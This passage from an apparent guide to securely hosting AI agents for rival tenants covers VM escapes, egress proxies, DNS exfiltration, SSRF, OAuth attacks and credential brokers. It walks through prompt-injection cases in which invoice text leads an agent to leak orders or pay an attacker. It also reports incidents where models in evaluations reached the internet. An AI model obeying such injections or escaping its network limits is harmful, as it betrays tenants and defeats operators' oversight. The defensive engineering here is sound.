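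PwnEscape, a Linux kernel flaw, shows that a microVM still depends on the host's kernel. According to iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout*, the flaw was in neither Firecracker nor KVM, and tenants cannot fix it from inside their virtual machines. The operator has to update the host's kernel and reboot. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that a researcher read host memory from Vercel's live sandboxes but ran code on a host only in laboratory tests. Those tests ran Firecracker as administrator without its jailer, which iTnews notes is not how production systems are meant to run. AWS said its own EC2, Lambda and Fargate services were not affected.

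Januscape requires nested virtualisation, which means running one virtual machine inside another. SC Media's *Linux bug dormant for 16 years can cause a VM escape* explains that most standard deployments don't run the faulty code, but nested virtualisation makes it run again. Operators should therefore turn the feature off for tenants, who rarely need it.

Containers have a worse record because they expose much more of the kernel. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* counts 5,976 Linux kernel vulnerabilities published in 2026 by about October, and quotes the security company Depthfirst as saying that containers are no longer a security boundary. The count overstates the danger, since the kernel's maintainers assign a number to almost any fix that might affect security, and few of those flaws allow an escape. Hardening also helps. Cybernews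 describes one flaw, which the maintainers patched in July, that an attacker can use only with the network administration capability, which OpenClaw's profile removes. But Depthfirst's conclusion is sound for Acme and Birch, because one usable kernel flaw in a year is enough to let one competitor read the other's files. The operator can shorten that exposure by patching quickly, but this does not protect against flaws that nobody has reported.

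### Mistakes that a strong sandbox does not prevent

A microVM protects tenants from each other only if they never share one. To save start-up time, platforms keep sandboxes running between jobs. If Birch's script leaves a background process in a sandbox and Acme's job runs there next, the process can read Acme's invoice without escaping the sandbox. Edera's developers suggest starting sandboxes early and leaving them idle until needed, which is safe as long as each is used only once. Fly.io's method is to save the environment before running untrusted code and restore the clean copy afterwards. Neither method cleans up what the agent stores elsewhere. As Zou and colleagues point out, a sandbox does not stop injected text from ending up in an agent's long-term memory, where later jobs will read it.

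Snapshots can expose one tenant's secrets to another because they copy everything in memory. If the operator takes a snapshot after the sandbox has loaded Acme's database password, every sandbox restored from it, including Birch's, holds that password. Restored sandboxes can also start with the same random-number state and so generate the same secret keys. *Readie* warns that letting different requests share live memory can weaken the isolation between them. The operator should take shared snapshots before any tenant's data or secrets arrive, give the random-number generator fresh input after each restore, and never share a snapshot between tenants if the sandbox had already done work when it was taken.

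Shared folders cross the boundary between sandboxes by design. Suppose all sandboxes can write to one cache of Python packages, which saves downloads. Birch's script can replace a package in the cache with a version that copies every file it can read, and Acme's next job will import it even though Acme's microVM is intact. Tan and colleagues recommend filling package caches in advance to avoid slow downloads. On a shared host, the operator should fill the cache and give sandboxes read-only access, so that no tenant can change what another one runs.

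The software that shares host folders with a sandbox can also fail. The Hacker News' *Critical Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious Guest Code Read and Modify macOS* (2026) covers two flaws in Docker Sandboxes, which runs coding agents in microVMs. The flaws could expose host files or sockets outside the folder the user chose to share. Docker fixed both in version 0.42.0, and nobody had reported an attack that used them.

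A socket is a channel through which programs on one machine send each other requests, and some sockets give access to controls for the whole machine. Developers often mount Docker's control socket inside a container so that a tool can build or start other containers. A script that reaches the socket can request a new container with the host's entire disk attached, and Docker will create it because the request is valid. This requires no kernel flaw, and limiting the script's own capabilities and system calls doesn't prevent it. The operator should never mount such a socket in a tool's sandbox. If Acme's agent needs to start containers, it should use a small service on the host that accepts only requests for Acme's approved images.

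Graphics processors are hard to share safely. Firecracker supports no accelerators and cannot pass hardware through to a guest, according to an AWS post introducing it. Tan and colleagues consider gVisor easier to use with graphics processors. But this use lets the script reach the processor's driver in the host kernel, and two tenants on one card also share its memory and timing. If Acme's agent needs to run its own model for reading scanned invoices, the simplest arrangement is to assign a whole card to Acme and clear the card's memory before giving it to anyone else.

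Even when every other path is closed, one tenant can learn about another from how long its own work takes, because programs on one server compete for the same caches, memory and kernel locks. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) measured one kind of competition by running a memory-hungry program for 80 minutes while adding up to seven similar neighbours, one every ten minutes. Under both runc and gVisor, the program slowed down as neighbours arrived because all of them waited for the same lock in the host kernel. Under Firecracker, it was barely affected once it had started, since the virtual machine already held its memory. Birch could use slowdowns like these to detect when Acme is busy, though reading Acme's data from them would be far harder. Edera's developers exclude timing channels from their security goals as "unavoidable on shared infrastructure". An operator can reduce them by giving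 each tenant its own processor cores, but a tenant that cannot accept the remaining risk needs its own machine.

### Capacity for 500 tenants

Suppose the service grows to 500 tenants of Acme's size. The operator could put each tenant's entire cell in a microVM that runs all day. Or it could keep the cells in hardened containers and start a microVM only while a script runs. Kubernetes expresses the extra cost of a microVM as a setting that the scheduler adds to each workload:

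```yaml
overhead:
  podFixed:
    memory: "120Mi"
    cpu: "250m"
```

The second value means a quarter of a processor. For the cells that run all day, the sum is:

```text
500 × 120 MiB  = 60,000 MiB, about 58.6 GiB of memory
500 × 0.25     = 125 processors
```

For microVMs on demand, the answer depends on how many scripts run at once. Assume that each tenant runs 60 scripts in the busiest hour, and that each takes 10 seconds plus 2.4 seconds to start:

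```text
500 × 60 scripts an hour     = 30,000 an hour, or 8.3 a second
8.3 a second × 12.4 seconds  = about 103 microVMs at once
103 × 120 MiB                = about 12.1 GiB of memory
103 × 0.25                   = about 26 processors
```

Doubling the result to allow for peaks gives 24 GiB and 52 processors, still less than half of what the permanent microVMs need. Firecracker's developers say one server can create up to 150 microVMs a second, so starting eight a second is not a problem.

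If each cell used its full 2 GB allowance, the cells would need about 1,000 GB of memory, and permanent microVMs would add only about 6% to that. Kubernetes' *KEP-688* attributes this overhead to the guest kernel, an agent and a start-up system in each virtual machine. With Firecracker's figure of 5 MB, which leaves these out, the permanent microVMs would need only 2.5 GB. The processor overhead matters more, because 125 processors would fill about two large servers before any tenant did any work. But it is a reservation, which the scheduler sets aside whether or not the microVM uses it, so an operator who measures lower use can reserve less. Microsoft uses the same quarter of a processor in its example for Kata, and notes that nothing caps what Kata's components on the host actually consume.

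Saving the difference weakens the isolation, because with microVMs on demand the 500 cells still share a kernel. An attacker who takes over Birch's gateway needs only one kernel flaw to reach Acme's. Since large, hostile tenants like Acme and Birch are few, the operator should give their cells permanent microVMs. On-demand microVMs suit small tenants with little to lose, provided no shell or script ever runs in the cell itself.

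### When the tenant does not trust the operator

These boundaries protect the host from the script and the tenants from each other, but they don't protect tenants from an administrator, who can read a virtual machine's memory from outside. A confidential virtual machine is meant to prevent this. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the host's software cannot access, and prevents the host from changing that memory unnoticed. AMD's version is called SEV-SNP, Intel's is TDX and Arm's is CCA.

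Encryption alone would not help Acme, since the operator could start an ordinary virtual machine and call it confidential. Remote attestation lets Acme check, in these steps:

1. Acme sends the service a random number.
2. The processor produces a report that contains this number, a hash of the software loaded when the virtual machine started, the processor's firmware version and a public key belonging to the virtual machine. It signs the report with a key that only the chip is supposed to hold.
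3. Acme checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates. The random number shows that the report is new.
4. Acme compares the hash with that of a version of the software that it has inspected, or that someone it trusts has inspected.
5. Acme encrypts its database password with the virtual machine's public key and sends it.

A valid report proves that known software started on a genuine processor with the protection switched on. It does not prove that the software is free of flaws, and it does not cover anything loaded later, such as a script the agent has just written, unless the original software checks it. The operator can still turn the machine off. If the model runs elsewhere, whoever runs it still receives the text of every customer email.

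Confidential computing slows tools moderately. *Airlock* (2026) describes a system that runs OpenClaw in a confidential virtual machine, which increased the average local tool call from 1.04 to 1.28 seconds. Disk-heavy tasks took no longer, memory-heavy ones took 20% longer and network-heavy ones 39% longer. These figures cover the whole system except for its record of agent actions, so encryption accounts for only part of the slowdown. Calls to the model made up over 70% of the total time, which makes much of the delay hard for users to notice. *Shielded but Lightweight* (2026) tests a design that gives each container its own protected area on Arm's CCA. A web server using this design handled 792 requests a second for small files, compared with about 820 under plain runc.

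The weak point of attestation is physical access to the server. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device costing under 1,000 dollars, placed between a server's memory and its processor. By recording encrypted memory traffic, they extracted the keys that Intel's processors use to sign attestation reports, and they also attacked AMD's version. An attacker with such a key can sign a report for a machine that has no protection. Battering RAM, published the same autumn, uses a 50-dollar device on an older type of memory and undermined AMD's attestation by a different method. Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks of this kind from the threats their products are meant to resist.

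That exclusion applies to the party Acme is worried about, since a hosting firm can open its own servers. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reaches a similar result for regulators who want to verify what an AI provider runs. It rates twenty monitoring, verification and enforcement mechanisms, counts subverted attestation among the threats, and finds none of the mechanisms adequate against a highly capable state that runs the system itself. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, and a second person checked seven of them, but the TEE.fail result supports the concern about attestation.

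Confidential virtual machines are worth paying for when Acme distrusts the hosting firm's administrators, who log in remotely, or fears that someone will break into the host's software. They are worth more when the servers are in a large cloud provider's data centre that the hosting firm's staff cannot enter, because the firm would then need the provider's help to attach a device to a server. If the hosting firm owns the building and Acme distrusts the firm itself, Acme should run its own server.

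## Limiting what a running tool can reach on the network

A microVM around Acme's invoice script keeps the script away from the host's memory and Birch's files, but it does not stop the script from sending data out over an ordinary connection. Suppose a line hidden in a customer's invoice leads Acme's agent to write a script that posts the day's orders to that customer's server. The script needs only the data Acme gave it and a connection the operator left open. That connection may also reach the databases and administration pages on the operator's private network.

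Hosts leave outbound connections open because agents need some of them. Fleet's cells, for example, have to call a model provider and chat services, so the separate networks that keep Acme's and Birch's containers apart do not restrict outbound traffic. OpenClaw's maintainers warn that this "is not an egress firewall" and leave it to the operator to restrict egress, or outbound traffic.

Limits on a tool's network access have to be enforced outside the tool, for example by network rules on the host, so that they also cover any child process the tool starts.

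### Deny by default

The operator should start by giving the sandbox no route to anywhere. The `--network=none` option in the earlier Docker command does this. If a script needs an outside service, the operator can put it on a network where it can reach a proxy, a program that makes connections on its behalf. Docker creates a network without a route to the outside like this:

```bash
docker network create --internal acme-jobs
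```

The operator then connects the proxy to both this network and an ordinary one. Setting the `HTTPS_PROXY` variable, which tells programs to use a proxy, is not enough by itself, because a hostile script can ignore it.

An internal network still lets containers reach the host at the network's gateway address, so the host's firewall has to block their access to any service that listens on all interfaces. Firewall rules written only for IPv4 leave IPv6 open. Blocking all outbound traffic by default leaves the exceptions as the remaining risk. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists this default among the changes the company made to its computing clusters.

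### A proxy with a list for each tenant

The proxy holds a list of permitted destinations, or allowlist, for each tenant. When a script requests a connection to `api.carrier.example`, the proxy identifies the tenant from the network the request arrived on, since the script could write any tenant's name in a header. It connects only if the destination is on that tenant's list.

For an encrypted connection, such a proxy can read only the host name and port. To also check the method and path, it has to decrypt the request, using a certificate authority that the sandbox trusts, and open a second encrypted connection to the destination. The proxy can then attach credentials without exposing them to the script. But Acme has to trust the proxy with its traffic in plain text, and programs that accept only one particular certificate will stop working.

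Permitted sites that accept uploads are the main weakness of an allowlist. If Acme's list includes a storage service where anyone can open an account, a script can upload Acme's orders to an attacker's account there. Code repositories, chat services and email services have the same problem. Path rules help if the account's name is in the path, but many services identify the account by an API key. An attacker can put their own key in the injected text, so the proxy has to remove any credential the script supplies.

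Even a site that only answers queries can receive data, because a script can put a customer's name in the URL it requests. The risk depends on who can read that data. An attacker can read their own storage account, but probably not a parcel carrier's access logs.

Permitted services can also have flaws that allow wider network access. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI cut most outside connections from its training and test environments but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. Its own security tests then found vulnerabilities in almost all of those services, and these vulnerabilities gave limited forms of internet access. OpenAI's testers had vast computing power, which few attackers on Acme would have, but the result is a good reason to keep the list of permitted services short and to run a separate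 proxy for each tenant. A flaw in a shared proxy could let Birch use Acme's connections.

### Name resolution under the host's control

Before a program connects to a named site, it queries a DNS resolver for the site's address. The resolver forwards the query to the domain's name server, which an attacker may run. A script can therefore send data out without connecting to the attacker by looking up a name such as `T3JkZXI.drop.example`, where the first part is encoded data, and the answer can carry data back.

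A DNS name can have up to 253 characters, enough for about 140 bytes of encoded data. If each of Acme Retail's 12,000 orders takes 100 bytes, the order list is 1.2 million bytes:

```text
1,200,000 / 140  = about 8,600 lookups
8,600 / 10 a second = about 14 minutes
```

The safest arrangement is to give the sandbox no DNS resolver. The script passes the host name to the proxy, which resolves it only if it is on the tenant's list. The operator should check that the container software enforces this, because on some hosts, older versions of Docker forwarded lookups from internal networks to outside resolvers (CVE-2024-29018).

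OpenAI had a similar gap. On 20 September 2026, a DNS path bypassed the network restrictions on one of its training environments, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* attributes the bypass to a misconfigured DNS server. OpenAI has since limited lookups to a short list of domains and record types, and added blocks at two independent layers, either of which would have blocked the bypass.

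A list of permitted domains still leaves a gap if outsiders can create names under one of them. If the operator permits every name ending in `.storage.example`, and the storage company lets customers run their own name servers for names under it, an attacker can become a customer and receive lookups again. Listing full host names avoids this.

### Private addresses and the metadata service

Most cloud providers run a metadata service at 169.254.169.254, an address that works only from inside a virtual machine. Programs use it to read the machine's settings and often to obtain temporary credentials for the cloud account. If Acme's script can reach it from the operator's server, the script may obtain the operator's credentials, which could give it access to both companies' storage.

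The proxy and the host's firewall should therefore block this address along with the other internal ranges. Model Context Protocol's security guidance lists them:

| Range | Use |
|---|---|
| 10.0.0.0/8, 172.16.0.0/12, 192.168.0.0/16 | Private IPv4 networks |
| 127.0.0.0/8 and ::1 | The machine itself |
| 169.254.0.0/16 | Link-local addresses, including the metadata service |
| fc00::/7 and fe80::/10 | Private and link-local IPv6 |

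The guidance advises developers not to write this check themselves, because the same address can be written in several ways. For example, many programs accept 2852039166 or 0xA9FEA9FE as 169.254.169.254. A filter that looks for the text "169.254.169.254" will miss both, so the check should use a well-tested library and examine the numerical address.

Blocking private and link-local address ranges doesn't protect every internal service. Alibaba Cloud's metadata service is at 100.100.100.200, outside those ranges, and an operator may run an internal service on a public address that accepts connections only from the operator's own machines. Denying every destination that isn't on an allowlist protects both, provided that nobody adds them to the list.

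### Checking the address again

A site can answer a request with a redirect, which tells the client to fetch another address instead. Many HTTP libraries follow redirects automatically, so a host that checks only the first address can fetch one it would have refused.

DNS rebinding, described earlier as an attack through an employee's browser, also works against the host if a name's address changes between the check and the connection. A careful fetch avoids both problems:

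1. Accept only `https` addresses, and check the host name against the tenant's list.
2. Resolve the name once, and refuse it if any of the returned addresses is in a blocked range.
3. Connect to the address that passed the check, without resolving the name again.
4. If the reply is a redirect, return to step 1 with the new address, and stop after a few rounds.

This procedure cannot detect what a permitted site does with a request. A translation or link-preview service, for instance, uses its own network to fetch pages on request, so a script that can reach the service can use it to contact almost any public site.

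### When the host fetches an address for somebody else

In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker gets a server to send a request that the attacker could not send directly. Suppose Acme's agent has a tool that downloads linked invoices, and a customer's email contains a link to the metadata service. The model copies the link into a tool call. If the tool runs outside the script's sandbox, on the operator's own network, the script's egress rules do not apply to it, and the reply, including any credentials, enters the model's context window.

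The MCP login flow creates the same risk even when the model plays no part. If Acme connects its agent to an attacker's MCP server, the client fetches several addresses that the attacker chose. These include the metadata link in the server's first reply, the authorization servers named in that metadata, and the login and token addresses those servers publish. On a rented service, the client makes these requests from the operator's data centre. If the token address points to an internal service, the request can change something there, and the resulting error messages can reveal which internal addresses exist. The host should give the tenant the same error for every refused fetch and keep the reason in its own log.

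Authorization servers face this risk too, because the preferred way for clients to identify themselves under the July revision is with a web address that the server fetches. An operator that runs its own authorization server should send those fetches through an egress proxy as well.

MCP's guidance requires clients that run on servers to consider SSRF, but only recommends the individual measures. An operator with mutually distrusting tenants should adopt all of them, since each leaves a gap:

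| Measure | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Require HTTPS | Direct requests to metadata services that use plain HTTP | Internal services that use HTTPS |
| Block private ranges | Requests to most internal addresses | Internal services on public addresses |
| Check each redirect | A harmless link that leads to an internal one | A name that changes address after the check |
| Pin the resolved address | DNS rebinding | A permitted site that forwards requests |
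| Use an egress proxy, such as Smokescreen | Code that skips the other checks | Whatever the proxy's own rules allow |

A tool that opens any link a customer sends cannot have a short allowlist. Its requests can also leak data, because the model has already read Acme's orders and chooses the address. Acme could limit the tool to links that appear exactly in the customer's email, so the model cannot add anything to them. For research on public pages, the tool could use a stored copy of the web instead of contacting outside sites. TechCentral.ie reports that OpenAI now uses one when it trains its most advanced models.

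### A policy for Acme's invoice script

Suppose the script reads an invoice, converts the amount to euros, checks whether the carrier has received the returned goods, and saves a summary. Most of this needs no network:

| Need | Source | Network access |
|---|---|---|
| The invoice | The host puts it in the job's directory | None |
| Python libraries | The operator's read-only cache | None |
| Exchange rates | The host downloads one file a day for all jobs | None |
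| Parcel status | `api.carrier.example` | One kind of request |
| Saving the summary | The script writes a file, and the host uploads it later | None |

Having the host save the summary removes the only destination that accepts uploads. In an illustrative format, the policy for the proxy is then short:

```yaml
tenant: acme
workload: invoice-script
default: deny
allow:
  - host: api.carrier.example
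    port: 443
    method: GET
    path: "^/v1/parcels/[0-9]{8}$"
    query: none
    body: none
    headers: fixed
    max_requests_per_job: 20
redirects: recheck
blocked_addresses: [private, loopback, link-local]
```

A hostile script could still encode data in the parcel numbers. Eight digits hold about 26.6 bits, so 20 requests could carry roughly 66 bytes out of the sandbox, and only to the carrier. Sending an order list of 1.2 million bytes would take more than 18,000 jobs.

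If an injected instruction then makes the script try other routes, the combined log from the proxy and the firewall might look like this:

```text
09:14:07 acme 7f3a ALLOW GET     api.carrier.example/v1/parcels/88120417
09:14:08 acme 7f3a DENY  CONNECT files.storage.example:443      reason=not-listed
09:14:08 acme 7f3a DENY  POST    api.carrier.example/v1/claims  reason=method
09:14:09 acme 7f3a DENY  GET     169.254.169.254/latest/        reason=link-local
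09:14:09 acme 7f3a DROP  udp     198.51.100.7:53                reason=no-route
```

The second line has no path because the proxy refused the connection before the script could send one. The last line records a DNS lookup that the firewall dropped. The script gets an error from the proxy after each `DENY`, but after the `DROP` it waits until it times out.

A blocked request may have an innocent cause. Some cloud providers' libraries automatically query the metadata service for credentials, and other libraries check for updates. An attempt to upload a file just after the script has opened a stranger's invoice deserves a closer look.

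The log must record whether anything left the sandbox, because a task can fail even when its connection succeeds. According to Mediafax, OpenAI sometimes treated an alert as a failed attempt because the agent had not obtained the information it was looking for, although requests had already reached outside services. In the September case, monitoring raised an alert after about 15 minutes and a reviewer started work three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. The proxy should therefore cut off a job automatically after a few refused requests.

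### Test environments that were online by mistake

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each learned that a test environment it believed to be isolated had an open connection to the internet. All three had used Irregular, a firm that runs security evaluations of AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the error to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The earliest incident was in April, but neither company knew about the connection until Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in July. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) reported a misconfiguration at Irregular, and Meta confirmed another the next day, according to Hamit's *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (2026). Anthropic later counted four incidents of its own, all from the same misconfiguration.

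The models were told they had no internet access, and the people running the tests believed it. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI identifies the faulty setting, so it is unclear which control failed, but the case shows that a wrong setting can last for months when nobody tries the connection. Anthropic concluded that checking every access path beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner, and later acknowledged that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

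The companies have since tightened their rules:

- **Anthropic, 31 August.** Cybersecurity evaluations run without internet access by default. The environment may reach only the model's API, the API keys stay outside it, and the evaluator verifies this configuration before every evaluation.
- **OpenAI, 18 August.** OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes network controls under which an attacker who compromises one workload or supporting service does not thereby gain access to the internet or other internal networks.
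- **OpenAI, 18 November.** According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company trains its frontier models with no live internet access, cuts the whole cluster off at the network and cloud level, and tests the containment continuously.

TechCentral.ie adds that OpenAI still considers complete isolation unfeasible, because some monitoring and testing needs outside connections. Acme's operator has the same difficulty, since its agents have to reach a model, a mail service and a carrier. It can at least adopt Anthropic's habit of verifying the configuration before each use, with a short test from inside Acme's sandbox:

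```bash
# only the last command may succeed
curl -m 5 --noproxy '*' https://probe.tools.example/direct
curl -m 5 https://probe.tools.example/through-proxy
curl -m 5 http://169.254.169.254/
nslookup acme-test.probe.tools.example
curl -m 5 https://api.carrier.example/v1/parcels/88120417
```

The operator should run its own probe server, along with that server's name server, and read their logs, because an error inside the sandbox may only mean that the request got out and the reply was lost. The operator should run the test whenever it creates or upgrades a cell or changes a network rule, and repeat it over IPv6 if the host has it.

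## Issuing and guarding credentials for tool calls

The egress proxy restricts where a request can go, but what the request can do there depends on the attached credential. If the refund tool holds a key that works for every tenant, one misled agent can spend any tenant's money.

### One key for everybody

Many tool servers start out with one fixed token or secret key. *MCPs identity crisis when security theatre meets enterprise reality* (peteski22, 2025) shows examples from the official MCP servers of Grafana, GitHub and Stripe. This setup suits a developer running the server on a laptop, and under the Model Context Protocol, servers that run as local programs should read their credentials from the environment.

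Suppose the operator instead runs one refund tool for 500 tenants and gives it a single key to a payment company. A line hidden in an invoice leads Birch's agent to request a refund on one of Acme's orders. The payment company accepts the request because the key covers both tenants. Only the host's own tenant check protects Acme, and one missing check exposes all 500 tenants. Arceo and Narsing call this tool-mediated disclosure, in which an agent uses its own credentials instead of the user's. The payment company's records would show only the operator's account, not who requested the refund.

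### Why the host may not forward the employee's token

The Model Context Protocol forbids token passthrough, in which the host would forward the token that the Acme employee logged in with. Forwarding it would at least preserve the employee's identity, but a server that calls another service needs a separate token from that service's authorization server.

The employee's token names the tool host as its audience, so the refund service can accept it only by skipping the audience check. If it does, anyone who obtains such a token can call the service directly and avoid the host's rate limits and the manager's approval. According to the Model Context Protocol's security guidance, the service's logs may also show the wrong program as the source of a request, which makes incidents harder to investigate.

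*AI Identity* (2026) argues that plain OAuth pushes developers towards one of two mistakes, letting an agent replay the user's token or giving it a broad fixed key. In both cases, nobody can tell afterwards whether the user or the agent acted.

### How an attacker skips the consent page

A host that connects to outside services can also become a confused deputy during login. Suppose the operator has registered the host with a mail provider as a single OAuth client, and all tenants connect their mailboxes through it. The host also lets new MCP clients register themselves. The attack then works as follows:

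1. An Acme employee connects a mailbox through the host. The mail provider asks for consent and leaves a cookie in the browser that records it.
2. Birch registers a client of its own with the host and gives an address that Birch controls as the place to send login codes.
3. Birch sends the employee a link that starts a login for this new client.
4. The employee clicks on it. The mail provider finds the cookie, recognises the host's client and skips the consent page.
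5. The host sends its own login code to Birch's address. Birch exchanges the code for a token and reads the employee's mail through the host.

PKCE does not help, because Birch started the login and knows the secret. The weakness is that the employee consented to the host, and the mail provider cannot distinguish the clients behind it.

MCP therefore requires such a host to ask for the user's consent itself, separately for each client, before sending the browser to the outside service. Its page must name the client, list the permissions and show the address that will receive the code. The host keeps a list of the clients each user has approved, and accepts only an address that exactly matches the registered one. It must not set the cookie that tracks the login until the user approves, since an attacker could otherwise bypass the page.

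Proxies that still support self-registration remain exposed. The operator should show the same page to clients that identify themselves with a web address, because anyone can publish one.

### Exchanging the employee's token for a narrower one

Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define the standard way to trade one token for another (RFC 8693). Suppose Acme's refund service trusts Acme's authorization server. A refund then takes five steps:

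1. The employee logs in and authorises the tool host to request refunds. The host receives a token that is valid only at the host.
2. When the agent calls the refund tool, the host sends this token to Acme's authorization server as the `subject_token`. It adds an `actor_token` that identifies the agent, and names the refund service as the target.
3. The authorization server checks both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for this employee. The employee's token can carry a `may_act` claim that names the permitted agent.
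4. The authorization server issues a new token that names both of them, works only at the refund service, permits one operation and expires after five minutes.
5. The host sends the new token with the refund request, and the refund service checks it before paying.

In step 2 the host also has to authenticate itself. Jones and colleagues warn that otherwise anyone with a stolen token could exchange it for other tokens.

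OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693) distinguishes delegation from impersonation. When an agent calls a refund service for an employee, an impersonation token names only the employee, so the service cannot tell that an agent was involved. A delegation token also names the agent, in an `act` claim. If the agent hands the work to a sub-agent, a further exchange can nest one `act` claim inside another. The refund service may base its decision only on the token's top-level claims and the current actor, and must treat earlier actors as informational.

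A single token requested for several services and several permissions grants every permission at every service. If the host requests one token for the order database and the refund service, with permission to read orders and issue refunds, the token grants both permissions at both services. The host should request a separate token for each call.

### The token for the 480-euro refund

An ordinary scope such as `refunds:issue` cannot express an amount or a payee. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, add a field called `authorization_details` for this purpose (RFC 9396), and their main example is a bank transfer in euros. Adapted to Acme's refund, the new token could contain:

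```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.acme.example",
  "sub": "employee-17",
  "act": {
    "iss": "https://platform.tools.example",
    "sub": "acme-refund-agent"
  },
  "aud": "https://refunds.acme.example",
  "iat": 1796467200,
  "exp": 1796467500,
  "jti": "c41f09e2",
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "https://acme.example/refund",
    "actions": ["issue"],
    "identifier": "A-1041",
    "instructedAmount": { "currency": "EUR", "amount": "480.00" },
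    "creditorAccount": { "iban": "DE02100100109307118603" }
  }]
}
```

The token is valid for five minutes. The refund service checks its signature, issuer, audience and expiry, then compares its order, amount and account with those in the request. The service also records the identifier in `jti` and refuses a second request that carries it, because the same refund could otherwise be sent twice before the token expires.

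Acme's developers have to write some of these rules themselves. The authorization server must reject a request with an unknown type, or with an unknown or missing field, but Lodderstedt and colleagues offer no general method for deciding whether one set of details permits less than another. The standard also requires text to be compared exactly, without normalising it, so "480" and "480.00" do not match. Since the model's tool call contains the number 480, the host should convert every amount to cents before comparing.

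The payee needs the most care. The host should take the account number from the order record, not from the model's arguments. Otherwise, an invoice containing a prompt injection can supply the attacker's account number, and Acme's authorization server will sign a valid token for a payment to the attacker.

### Tokens that the holder can narrow

Token exchange needs a reachable authorization server for every new token. Capability tokens let the holder narrow its own authority without asking anyone. The best-known kind, the macaroon, dates from 2014 and builds on a keyed hash (HMAC), which only someone with the key can compute:

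```text
s0 = HMAC(K,  "refunds for acme-retail")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "amount at most 500 EUR")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "order = A-1041")
```

Acme's refund service holds the secret K. The agent receives the first two lines of text with s1, adds a condition as the third line and computes s2. It hands a sub-agent all three lines with s2. The sub-agent can add further conditions but cannot remove one, because nobody can compute s1 from s2. The refund service recomputes the chain from K and checks each condition.

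Anyone who can verify a macaroon can also create one, since both need K. *AIP* (2026), a proposal for agent credentials, therefore considers macaroons suitable within one organisation where every verifier is trusted. Google DeepMind has proposed macaroon-based delegation tokens for agents. *AIP* also argues that token exchange leaves no record of the original chain of authority. That claim is too strong, because nested `act` claims can record the chain, though the standard does not require them.

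Another proposal, *HDP* (2026), keeps the whole history of a delegation in one signed record that anyone can verify offline. Offline checking makes early cancellation harder, because the service cannot detect that Acme has withdrawn its permission. For a single refund, it is worth making one extra network request to check. Macaroons are more attractive when an agent splits a large batch among many sub-agents that all call the same service.

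### The credential broker

Most of the services Acme uses will support none of this. A parcel carrier issues an API key, and a mail provider issues its own OAuth tokens. A credential broker stores these credentials outside the sandbox.

Acme's script sends its request to the broker without a credential. Like the egress proxy, the broker identifies the tenant and checks the request against Acme's policy, but it also adds Acme's key before forwarding it. It removes any copy of the key from the reply. Passing the key to the tool in an environment variable would be easier, but every program the tool starts would normally inherit the key.

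A broker stops an agent from leaking a key but not from misusing it. Suppose Acme's policy lets the agent read orders and send email. An injected instruction can make the agent read the order list and email it to a stranger, and the broker will attach a valid credential to both requests. *Bounded Agents* (2026) uses almost the same example to show the limit of scopes, since a token that permits two operations cannot stop an agent from combining them. To prevent the combination, the host needs a record of what the job has already done. It could then, for example, let a job that has read the order list email only the customer whose message it is answering.

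### The Composio breach

A broker also collects many tenants' credentials in one place. Composio runs a service much like the one Acme and Birch rent, in which agents call outside applications through users' connected accounts. Composio (2026) reported that an attack in May 2026 leaked credentials for 5,001 GitHub connections, 12 Gmail connections and a few connections to other applications, about 0.3% of its active connections in total. The attacker probably also had access to a cache that held 5,241 of Composio's own API keys.

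The attacker first got into an internal AI tool that monitored Composio's infrastructure and reported failures. That tool gave access to a system that repairs connectors automatically. The attacker then registered malicious tool definitions and ran code in the sandbox where Composio executes tools. The bulletin does not describe how the attacker got from the sandbox to the tokens. Hyperagent's *Composio Security Incident* (2026) confirms the breach from a customer's side and reports that Composio told Hyperagent that some of its users' GitHub tokens were affected.

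The attacker also used Composio employees' stolen Gmail tokens to sign in to other systems that let people log in through an emailed link. Acme should therefore connect its agent to a support mailbox that never receives login links or password resets.

Composio's current design is stricter, according to O'Leary's *Two questions every security review asks us* (2026). Each tool call runs in its own container, which receives one credential for that call and then disappears. The customer's application chooses whose credential to use, and the model's arguments cannot change it. Composio stores only hashes of its own API keys, so a stolen database would not contain usable keys. O'Leary works for the company, but the description is specific enough for a customer to test.

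A malicious tool could still read the one credential in its container. An operator can avoid this by attaching the credential in a separate proxy that never runs tool code. O'Leary also acknowledges that an injected instruction has all the session's permissions, and leaves human approval to the customer's application.

### Storing each tenant's secrets

The broker should encrypt Acme's and Birch's credentials under different keys. O'Leary describes an arrangement in which each project has its own encryption key, and a master key in a cloud provider's key service encrypts the project keys. Composio recommends that customers create one project for each of their own tenants.

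Separate keys for each tenant protect against someone who copies the database, but not against an attacker who takes over a broker process that can use all the keys. The operator should run a separate broker for each tenant and configure the key service so that each broker can use only its own tenant's key.

A tenant can also hold the master key. Composio offers a version in which a proxy in the customer's cloud handles the credentials and Composio cannot decrypt them. The customer can make every stored credential unreadable at once by withdrawing the master key, but a credential already copied in plain text keeps working until the outside service revokes it.

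### Refresh tokens and revocation

A five-minute token expires before an overnight batch of refunds can finish. OAuth usually handles this with a refresh token, a long-lived credential that a client can trade for new access tokens without a person present. Anyone who steals a refresh token can do the same, so it should never leave the broker.

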